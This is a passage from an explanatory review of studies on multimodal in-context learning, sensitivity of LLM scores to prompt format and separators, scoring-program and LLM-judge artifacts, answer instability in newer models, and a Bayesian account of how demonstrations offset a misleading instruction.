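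With OpenFlamingo, an early open model for images and text, accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the query's own dataset. With demonstrations from the other dataset, it rose little or not at all, and sometimes fell. Two later models gave these accuracies, in per cent, with randomly chosen demonstrations:

| Model | Questions | No demonstrations | 16 from the same dataset | 16 from the other |
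|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2 8B | TextVQA | 64.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| IDEFICS2 8B | OK-VQA | 56.5 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | TextVQA | 79.1 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | OK-VQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

The harm is less general than the paper's summary suggests. IDEFICS2 did better on TextVQA with demonstrations from the other dataset than with TextVQA's own. Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse with more demonstrations, whichever dataset they came from.

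Part of the effect on OpenFlamingo came from the answer format. The scoring program accepted only exact matches to a reference answer, usually one or two words long, so it rejected a correct answer with one extra word. Demonstrations from the same dataset show the expected length, but those from another dataset can show the wrong length. Huang and colleagues conclude that such models might learn only the answer format.

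The paper also reports that models copied answers from the demonstrations. The right answer to the question about the rack on the bus is "bike", but the same figure includes a question about what some boxes are used for, with the answer "luggage". A model that repeats the answer to a similar question would get the rack question wrong. The paper gives only a few examples of copying and doesn't report how often it happened.

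Better evidence comes from choosing demonstrations that resemble the query instead of picking them at random. If a model copies answers, similar demonstrations should help when they come from the query's dataset, where their answers are often nearly right, and hurt when they come from another. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on OK-VQA rose from 54.1% to 59.1% with 32 similar demonstrations from OK-VQA, and fell to 48.6% with 32 from TextVQA. Copying would explain both changes, but so would the model learning to read the writing in the picture when it should use general knowledge.

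### Adding the reasoning to each example

A bare answer doesn't show how to reach it, so Huang and colleagues next added a rationale, a written explanation of the steps, to every demonstration. They tested newer models, including several trained to reason in writing before answering, on three datasets of harder questions. The reasoning models wrote most of the rationales themselves.

For these models, demonstrations with rationales usually worked better than demonstrations with answers only. The largest improvement was for LLaVA-CoT on M³CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning. With eight demonstrations, rationales raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 51.0%, but it scored 56.3% with no demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore lowered its accuracy either way, and the drop was smaller with rationales, perhaps because they matched the format the model had learned to write in.

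Most other models also gained little or lost accuracy. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO fell from 73.5% to 63.4% on M³CoT with eight demonstrations. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 71.4% to 74.7% on M³CoT when it reasoned in writing, and from 40.5% to 50.5% on OK-VQA when it answered directly.

Huang and colleagues tested whether bad rationales were to blame by basing the rationales on the datasets' own correct explanations. This never changed VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Another model, InternVL2.5-4B-MPO, improved by 3 to 7 points on M³CoT when they left out the demonstrations it had answered wrongly, but it still scored lower than it did with no demonstrations.

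Huang and colleagues infer that current models can't properly use demonstrations with images. Another possible explanation is that the models had little to learn from these demonstrations. The questions make sense without examples, and some of the models had already trained on the same datasets. InternVL2.5, for instance, had trained on four of the study's five datasets and scored between 97% and 98% on ScienceQA with no demonstrations.

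### A peacock with three legs

Wang and colleagues looked for a case where a model needs the demonstrations. They showed models an edited photograph of a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs it had. Models often answered "2", the usual number for a bird, either because they couldn't count the legs or because they could but relied on prior knowledge about peacocks.

The test has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. About half of the 1,160 pictures show something ordinary, and the rest have been altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Two people checked every picture without knowing the intended answer.

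The design rules out several shortcuts. The possible answers appear equally often in the demonstrations where possible, so a model can't gain by repeating the most common one. The demonstrations also mix ordinary and altered pictures, so the usual answer is often wrong. If the model learned only the format, its accuracy should rise about equally on both kinds of picture.

With 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained less, and their gains weren't concentrated on the altered pictures.

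Wang and colleagues then changed what the demonstrations showed, while the 32-billion-parameter model kept counting animals' legs:

| Demonstrations (16) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Naming the colours of plain shapes | 20.2% |

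The blank images are a good control because they leave the questions, answers and prompt length unchanged. The model did worse with them than with no demonstrations, so the improvement depended on the pictures. Counting plain shapes gave about half of the full gain, even though it had nothing to do with animals.

The demonstrations helped even when the question began with a misleading hint, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs". Without demonstrations, the hint lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy was 51.0%, nearly the same as without the hint.

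Measurements inside the network fit this account. After 16 demonstrations, the model gave less weight to the parts of the picture that it represented as "peacock" and more to those it represented as legs. When Wang and colleagues blocked the "peacock" parts without giving demonstrations, counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of other parts, chosen at random, lowered it by 3.9 points.

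Because the demonstrations contain so many odd pictures, a model could still learn the shortcut of avoiding the usual answer instead of looking more carefully. On the colour task, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered pictures but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. A model that read the colour should be as accurate on a pink flamingo as on a green one. The fall is much smaller than the gain, so this shortcut can't be the main explanation, but it may have contributed.

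The results also varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations. In the leg-counting task, the 32-billion-parameter model gained an average of 20.7 points, but the standard deviation between ten sets of 16 demonstrations was 14.6 points.

### Comparing the two studies of images

The two studies agree on the model they share, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, though their results seem to conflict. In the first study, the model barely benefited from randomly chosen demonstrations. In the second, 16 demonstrations from the right task lowered its accuracy on all five tasks, by as much as 21.7 points for traffic signs.

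Nor did all the larger models in the second study benefit much. Wang and colleagues list overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points for five models with around 30 billion parameters. Their separate scores for each task don't support all of these. If we weight those scores by the number of pictures, we get the following gains:

| Model | Gain listed overall | Gain calculated from the task scores |
|---|---|---|
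| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | 2.3 |

The scores with demonstrations agree fairly well in most cases, so the studies differ mainly in the scores without them. By the lower figures, the older Qwen2.5-VL learned almost nothing from its demonstrations, even at 32 billion parameters, while three newer models learned a good deal. Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from testing different models.

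The choice of demonstrations also matters. In the table of leg-counting results, examples of counting raised the score, while examples of colour naming or sign reading mostly lowered it. Huang and colleagues introduced a similar mismatch when they drew some of their demonstrations from a dataset with different demands. Both datasets contain questions about photographs, but reading a shop sign has little in common with knowing what a bus rack is for.

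The second study is stronger evidence on whether models can use the content of demonstrations, because it controls for format, length and answer frequency. The first is a better guide to ordinary use, where people rarely have balanced examples of the exact task. Its finding that demonstrations often don't help still holds for many models.

Wang and colleagues tested counting on drawings of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where knowledge of animals couldn't interfere. Demonstrations raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. The model could already count a few legs, and the demonstrations got it to do so, but they didn't teach it to count higher. Examples can supply a missing fact, such as a Kalamang word, but sixteen of them may not teach a model to interpret a new sensor's signal if it lacks that skill.

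## How much does prompt format change the answers, and is the model to blame?

Anyone who writes demonstrations must also choose a layout for them. The shelter could write "Pet: cat" or "PET - cat", and separate demonstrations with a line break, a comma or a hash sign. Few people think hard about these choices, and many papers don't report them. Studies from 2023 onwards found that such choices could change a model's score by tens of percentage points. In 2025 another group replied that much of this variation came from the programs that score the answers, and that the models themselves were fairly steady. Their reply holds up well for questions asked without demonstrations, but is less informative about prompts that have to teach the model something.

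### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues' search procedure, FormatSpread, picks candidate prompt formats from their grammar of equivalent formats. When it relabels a list of options, from "(A)" to "[I]" or "1.", it also changes the instruction to match. A few rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break after each label when all the fields are on one line.

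Testing hundreds of formats on every item would be expensive. The search therefore works like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who wants to find the best one without wasting many coins on the rest. The technique is called Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracy, which narrows as results come in:

```
draw for format i   ~ Beta(a_i + right answers so far, b_i + wrong answers so far)
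next format to test = the one with the highest draw
```

The starting values a_i and b_i reflect the accuracy of the task's original format. The search uses half of its budget to look for the highest draw and the other half to look for the lowest. In the first half, draws for a format with few results vary widely, so it may still be tested, while a format that keeps failing soon stops being tested. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, the search came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

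The main experiment used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations that stayed the same in every format. With only ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote 76 points, which is the extreme case for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. A larger search, over 320 formats, found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 6.4 and 56.2. Scores on a typical task therefore varied by far less than 76 points, but still by enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

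Larger models, more demonstrations and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect of prompt format. Formats also did not seem inherently good or bad. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, switching to a different format reversed the lead, again by at least 2 points, 14% of the time.

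Changing a format one detail at a time didn't steadily improve accuracy either. Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of a format and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is how often three numbers in random order would steadily rise or fall. A user is therefore unlikely to find the best format by making small changes and keeping those that help.

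### Templates that suit one model and not another

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, varied the wording of prompts as well as the punctuation. They tested 21 models, from 770 million to 70 billion parameters, on four common classification tasks. For film reviews, they combined 4 ways to introduce the review, 9 ways to give the answer (such as "sentiment: positive" or "It was positive"), 2 separators between review and answer, and 3 between demonstrations, for a total of 216 templates.

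A poor template could lower even the strongest models' accuracy to that of random guessing. For some of the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy was as much as 35% of the mean. It was calculated across ten templates with each of three sets of demonstrations, so part of the variation comes from the choice of demonstrations.

A template that worked well with one model often worked poorly with another, even one in the same family. The best template also changed with the demonstrations and with the method for turning the model's probabilities into an answer.

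This casts doubt on some published improvements to in-context learning, because a new method can look better simply because it was tested with a good template. Voronov and colleagues retested two methods for choosing demonstrations, z-ICL and ITM, each originally evaluated with a single template. Across ten random templates, z-ICL generally did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. ITM raised average performance in most cases, but its results still varied widely between templates.

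### One character between the demonstrations

An even smaller change is enough to move some scores. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, left the questions and demonstrations alone and varied only the character between one demonstration and the next. They tried 30 characters. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, with the spreads on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for comparison:

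| Model | MMLU, best | MMLU, worst | MMLU, average | MMLU spread | ARC spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 | 45.6 | not given |

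GPT-4o's standard deviation of 8.8 points exaggerates its sensitivity to the choice of separator, because more than half of the variance comes from the question mark, with which it scored 36 points below its average. Its scores with most of the other separators must have been much closer together. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a line break, scoring 12 points above its average, and many people would choose a line break anyway. Ordinary users may therefore rarely encounter the worst cases.

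Some of the widest gaps between formats appeared when the model had to learn from the demonstrations. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B sorted bank customers' questions into classes with uninformative names such as "class_00". Its accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. In another test, it had to look up an entry in a small dictionary in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. It gave the right entry 25% more weight with line breaks than with spaces.

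Demonstrations are full of spaces, so when a space also separated them, the model may have been unable to tell where one ended. Naming the separator improved accuracy, which supports this explanation. When Su and colleagues added a line stating which character separated the demonstrations, Llama 3.1 70B's average on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. On ARC-Challenge, where the separator had mattered little, the gain was only 1.5 points.

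### When the scoring program misreads an answer

All these results depend on a program that decides whether an answer is right. Some programs compare the probabilities the model gives to the allowed options and take the highest as its answer. Others let the model write an answer and then look for the expected text in it. Either kind can misjudge the answer if the model favors an unexpected wording.

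For their main results, Sclar and colleagues ranked the options by probability. When they looked for an exact match instead, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated with the share of outputs that were valid answers (0.64 to 0.96), so many low scores came from formats in which the model often gave no usable answer.

The choice of scoring rule could even reverse a result. One task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Under the probability rule, accuracy was 4.3% when the labels had colons ("passage:" and "answer:") and 82.6% when they didn't. Under exact matching, what appears to be the same pair of formats scored 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. If the same model produced both results, at least one rule was measuring something other than the model's ability to do the task.

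Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this suspicion on seven models and six benchmarks. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three required written answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce 12 templates shared by the multiple-choice benchmarks and another 12 for each of the other benchmarks.

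The multiple-choice templates label the options with letters or numbers and differ in how they prompt for the answer. One specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another just ends with "Response:".

Hua and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. The first used rigid rules. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options. For questions about stories, they counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". The second used another language model as a judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

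On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rigid rule ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the mean was 0.90 and the standard deviation only 0.005. The rule's lowest score, 0.25, is what random guessing among four options would give, so with that template the rule apparently captured none of the model's ability to answer the questions. That could happen if the template asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen". The most likely next word is then "I", and the probability the model gives to "A" or "B" at that point means little.

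The paper also gives 0.17 as the range of Gemma 2's accuracy under the judge, which can't be right. For a given standard deviation, the range of 12 scores is widest when one score lies at each extreme and the other ten lie exactly in the middle:

```
largest possible range = standard deviation × √(2 × 12) = 0.005 × 4.9 = 0.024
```

A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point may have slipped.

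The judge also made the order of the models more stable. These are the average rank correlations between pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Rigid rule, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison. The three commercial models scored about 94% or more on ARC-Challenge and the four open ones about 90% or less, so including the commercial models makes the ranking more likely to stay the same from template to template. Among the open models alone, the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, still changed a good deal between templates.

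Rigid rules for comparing answers can work well. On MATH, the program simplifies the algebra before comparing two answers, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) found similar scoring failures among 140,000 answers from four 2024 models. It asked each question in five ways, for example by requesting plain text, labelled fields or JSON. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma 2 9B, 22 for Mistral 7B and 2 for Qwen2.5 72B.

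Most of this came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The JSON prompt included an instruction not to use Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a Markdown code marker. The program could read only 2.8% of them, and Phi-4's measured accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen's answers were about equally readable in every format, and its accuracy barely changed. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off some answers in the format where reasoning came first.

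Whether the model is to blame for this depends on how it is used. Phi-4 could evidently answer many of the questions, because it scored far better in other formats. But it didn't follow an instruction, and if the shelter's software requires JSON, an answer it can't parse is as useless as a wrong one.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues hardly tested the layout of demonstrations. Their multiple-choice templates contain no demonstrations. Only their MATH prompts included them, and there they changed the demonstrations along with the template. FormatSpread, *Mind Your Format* and the separator study all varied how demonstrations look, so steady scores on questions without demonstrations don't contradict those studies.

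However, the judged scores raise doubts about the size of the earlier effects. When Su and colleagues did not name the separator in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.7% on ARC-Challenge with the best of the 30 separators. The same model scored about 83% in the study that used a judge. Gemma 2 9B scored 69.7% with the best separator and 90% with the judge. The two groups posed the questions differently, but gaps this large suggest that the separator study missed many correct answers the models could have given. Some of its spread across separators may therefore also come from the measurement.

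The same may be true of the older models in FormatSpread. When Hua and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, scoring answers with the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 0.141 to 0.018.

Individual answers still changed with the template. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using Gemma 2's answers for the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1 mini's for the rest. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the models always chose the most likely next word.

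A user who switches templates once would see fewer changes than 27%, since with 12 templates a single odd answer is enough to count. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, which allows a better estimate:

```
kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance
```

Across all six benchmarks together, two templates picked at random gave different results on at most about 9% of the questions. This limit is (1 − 0.813) × 50%, where 0.813 is the kappa and 50% is the most disagreement that chance could produce when answers are scored only as right or wrong. For GPQA Diamond, where kappa was 0.671, the limit is 16%.

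If Gemma 2's accuracy on the sample was its usual 90%, two templates would differ on about 4% of the ARC-Challenge questions. This small share is still several times the standard deviation in accuracy, which was half a percentage point, because gains on some questions mostly cancelled out losses on others.

### Judges depend on wording too

A language model used as a judge could bring back the weakness it was meant to remove. The scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge are weak evidence of this. Their standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers but 0.020 when Gemini judged its own.

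Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges directly. They included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but no OpenAI model. Each judge saw 880 items, each with two instructions that were meant to ask the same thing. For example, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The researchers ran each instruction twice, so that they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency:

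```
effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings
                      − agreement between two runs of the same wording
```

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of rewordings. The effect was therefore −20.6 percentage points. These are the averages over the judges:

| Task | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|
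| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice, after they had already seen some results. Only the losses on coherence and truth clearly exceeded this threshold once they accounted for the fact that models from the same company tend to behave alike. Much of the coherence loss is due to the five-point rating scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the ratings were reduced to "high" and "low", the loss shrank to 7.4 points.

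A model can show a small loss because its answers were already inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence, but its answers matched on just 67% of repeats, so agreement had less room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues left such cases out of the averages.

These judges had a harder task than the one in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They had to decide whether a statement was true, while Hua and colleagues' judge only had to compare each reply with a reference answer. That judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' overall (a kappa of 0.92), but less closely on questions about stories (0.67). It also used the same instruction whichever template had produced the reply, so the effect of the instruction's wording should mostly be to raise or lower all the scores together. The sensitivity found in *JudgeSense* is a bigger concern when people use a judge to rate open-ended work.

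A model can look inconsistent because of a mistake in the test. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which its authors withdrew after review, one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a model that judged correctly under both wordings counted as inconsistent. The new instructions have passed automatic checks for such mistakes, but no independent reviewer has confirmed that the two instructions in every pair require the same judgment.

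### Newer models can have steady averages and unsteady answers

The three studies of demonstration layout cover no model newer than GPT-4o and the open models of 2024. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes another comparison from that period, which tested plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

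Romanou and colleagues included two more recent commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The table shows how many points the worst change in each group cost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests without demonstrations:

| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
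| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the changes tested, padding comes closest to changing format alone. It lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Damaged words lowered the commercial models' scores nearly as much as the open models'. Each drop is the worst of several single runs, so chance has probably inflated all of them a little.

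Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked at the individual results behind such averages in newer models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.20. They put irrelevant text, usually about 21,000 characters of made-up words, before each question and left the question itself unchanged. This tests distraction, not layout, but it shows how much results on individual questions can change while the average stays steady.

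Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it. For question i, change_i is the share of right answers with the text minus the share without it:

```
net change  = average of change_i over all questions
instability = average of |change_i| over all questions
```

If one question goes from 90% right to 50% and another from 30% to 70%, the net change is zero and the instability is 40 points. Random sampling alone would produce some instability, so the researchers estimated that amount from the answers without extra text and subtracted it. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers, which makes rigid matching an unlikely explanation. These are results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points except for the first column:

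| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Net change | Instability | Average loss in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

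Grok's average accuracy hardly moved because gains on other questions offset a 21-point drop on the worst-affected ones. Better scoring wouldn't remove these gains and losses, so at least this part of the problem lies with the models.

The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another, so developers can't make one list of fragile questions for all models. Accuracy was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

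Even ten tokens of nonsense affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues tried different kinds of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4, and the most instability came from a series of other questions with the model's own answers, which looks much like a set of demonstrations.

The models in these tests reasoned as little as their settings allowed. When GPT-4.1 worked through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a little reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. More reasoning didn't always help further, and losses on some questions were still large.

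Higher accuracy didn't guarantee more stable answers either. On the original MMLU, the finished version of Qwen3.5 9B was slightly more accurate than the base model it came from (73.8% against 72.5%) but less stable, with an instability of 6.3 points against 3.7. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training, instability first grew as the model learned to do the task. It rose again when the developers trained the model on examples of good answers, although accuracy changed only modestly.

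## Why would a model depend on wording it has seen before?

To predict the next word, a language model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, such as a list of film reviews with ratings or a list of English phrases with French translations. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that in-context learning works the same way, with the model using the prompt as evidence of which of the many tasks in its training data produced the text.

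On this account, a phrase that usually came with one task in training will point the model to that task, even if the user means something else. This also fits the finding that random answers in demonstrations often do little harm.

### An odd instruction against a few examples

Suppose the shelter's staff say a pet "goes" when somebody adopts it, and they begin their prompt with "How fast will each pet go?" They want to know how soon each pet will find a home, but such questions in the model's training data were mostly about running speed. The possible answers in both tasks are "quickly" and "slowly".

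Bayes' rule compares the two tasks by multiplying the evidence:

```
odds of the wrong task = prior odds × instruction ratio × (product of the N demonstration ratios)
```

Each ratio is the probability of that part of the prompt under the wrong task, divided by its probability under the right one. Suppose both tasks were equally common in training, so the prior odds are 1, and the instruction is 100 times likelier to appear with the running task. Suppose also that each answer in the demonstrations has a probability of 80% under the adoption task and 40% under the running task, which gives a ratio of 1/2. Then:

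```
odds of the wrong task = 100 / 2^N
```

| Demonstrations | Probability of the right task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 14 | 99.4% |

Seven demonstrations make the right task more likely than the wrong one, and 14 raise its probability above 99%. If the instruction favoured the wrong task by a factor of a million, reaching those two points would take 20 and 27 demonstrations. Thirteen more demonstrations are therefore enough to offset a bias 10,000 times larger.

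The choice of demonstrations can matter more than the size of the penalty. A nine-year-old dog with the answer "slowly" does little to distinguish the two tasks, because old dogs also run slowly. A three-week-old puppy with the answer "quickly" is more useful, because a puppy that young can barely walk. If each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of only 1.1, the shelter needs 49 of them to outweigh the original instruction, and no number is enough if they all fit both tasks equally well.

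### Instructions that never accompanied the task

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which training never paired an instruction with the intended task. It calls such an instruction unsupported, even if the words are common. For example, "revert" can mean "reply" in Indian English, but a model that knows the word from computer code, where it means "undo", may never have seen it in a request to draft an email.

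If the instruction has zero probability under the right task and more than zero under another, the ratio in favor of the other task is infinite. An ideal reasoner who applied Bayes' rule strictly would then rule out the right task permanently.

Tong and colleagues therefore replace the missing ratio with a finite one. A real network turns any instruction, even an unfamiliar one, into vectors and computes something from them. The researchers start from the score of a familiar instruction and extend it smoothly through the embedding space to the unfamiliar one. The extended score can't be checked against training data, so it is an assumption about how the model behaves.

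With a finite ratio, the argument is the same as in the shelter example. For N demonstrations, the bound is:

```
error ≤ β × e^(−αN) + ε
```

The error is the difference between the probability the model gives an answer and the probability that answer has under the intended task. The rate α depends on how much each demonstration helps distinguish the intended task from its closest alternative. The factor β covers everything that stays the same as demonstrations are added, including the odd instruction. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and the ideal reasoner. In the shelter example, β is 100, e^(−α) is 1/2 and ε is zero, so the bound is 0.78 after 7 demonstrations and 0.006 after 14.

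If we assume the penalty is finite and fixed, the exponential decrease follows almost immediately, because the evidence from the demonstrations keeps growing and the penalty doesn't. Tong and colleagues give this short argument in an appendix. Their longer proof adds an estimate of how large the penalty could be.

### Seven ways to place an instruction

A prompt can state its instruction once, or repeat some label with every demonstration. Tong and colleagues distinguish seven structures:

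| Structure | Example | Effect as demonstrations accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| One supported instruction | "Classify ticket priority" | Fixed |
| One unsupported instruction | "Revert" used to mean "reply" | Fixed penalty |
| The same supported label in every record | "task: sentiment" | Fixed |
| The same unsupported label in every record | "operation: Atlas", a company's private name | Fixed penalty |
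| Supported labels that vary | "sentiment", "tone" | Can add evidence for the right task |
| Unsupported labels that vary | "triage_acme", "route_7G" | Penalty can grow |
| A supported label with some misspellings | "sentiment", "sentimnet" | Penalty grows with the number of misspellings |

If somebody chose a label once and copied it into 50 records, it counts as only one piece of evidence about the task. If 50 companies each chose their own label, each label is a separate piece of evidence, and any of them may be misleading.

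Suppose each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of 2, as before, but has its own odd label that favours the wrong task by a factor of 1.5. Overall, each demonstration still favours the right task, by a factor of 1.33. If each label favours the wrong task by a factor of 3 instead, each demonstration makes the wrong task 1.5 times likelier relative to the right one, and 20 demonstrations favour it by more than 3,000 to 1. A few misspellings do less damage. If only one in every four demonstrations has such a label, four demonstrations favour the right task by about 5 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 if none do.

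This fails only if the labels consistently point to the same wrong task. Private names from 50 companies might instead point to different tasks, so that their effects partly cancel out. The general bound assumes the worst case for every label, so it may be too pessimistic about varied labels.

Earlier in the year, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) reached a similar result in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, using a different definition of a correct instruction. They count an instruction as correct if it is more likely to appear with the intended task than with any other, so an incorrect instruction may still have sometimes appeared with that task. They proved that a prompt template's influence generally shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, except when the demonstrations carry different incorrect instructions.

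### Do real networks behave like this?

Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, a three-digit addition problem with the answer 1345, after 1 to 50 demonstrations that were all sums but weren't always written with a plus sign. They measured the model's confidence by the log-probability of each correct digit. With plus signs, confidence hardly changed as they added demonstrations. With a multiplication sign in every demonstration, it changed a lot at first, then recovered and settled. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, confidence stayed low and kept fluctuating even with many demonstrations.

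The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single addition problem. The experiment compares consistent and varied signs, but it doesn't show that any of them was unsupported by the training data, because nobody outside the company can check whether that data ever paired a multiplication sign with addition.

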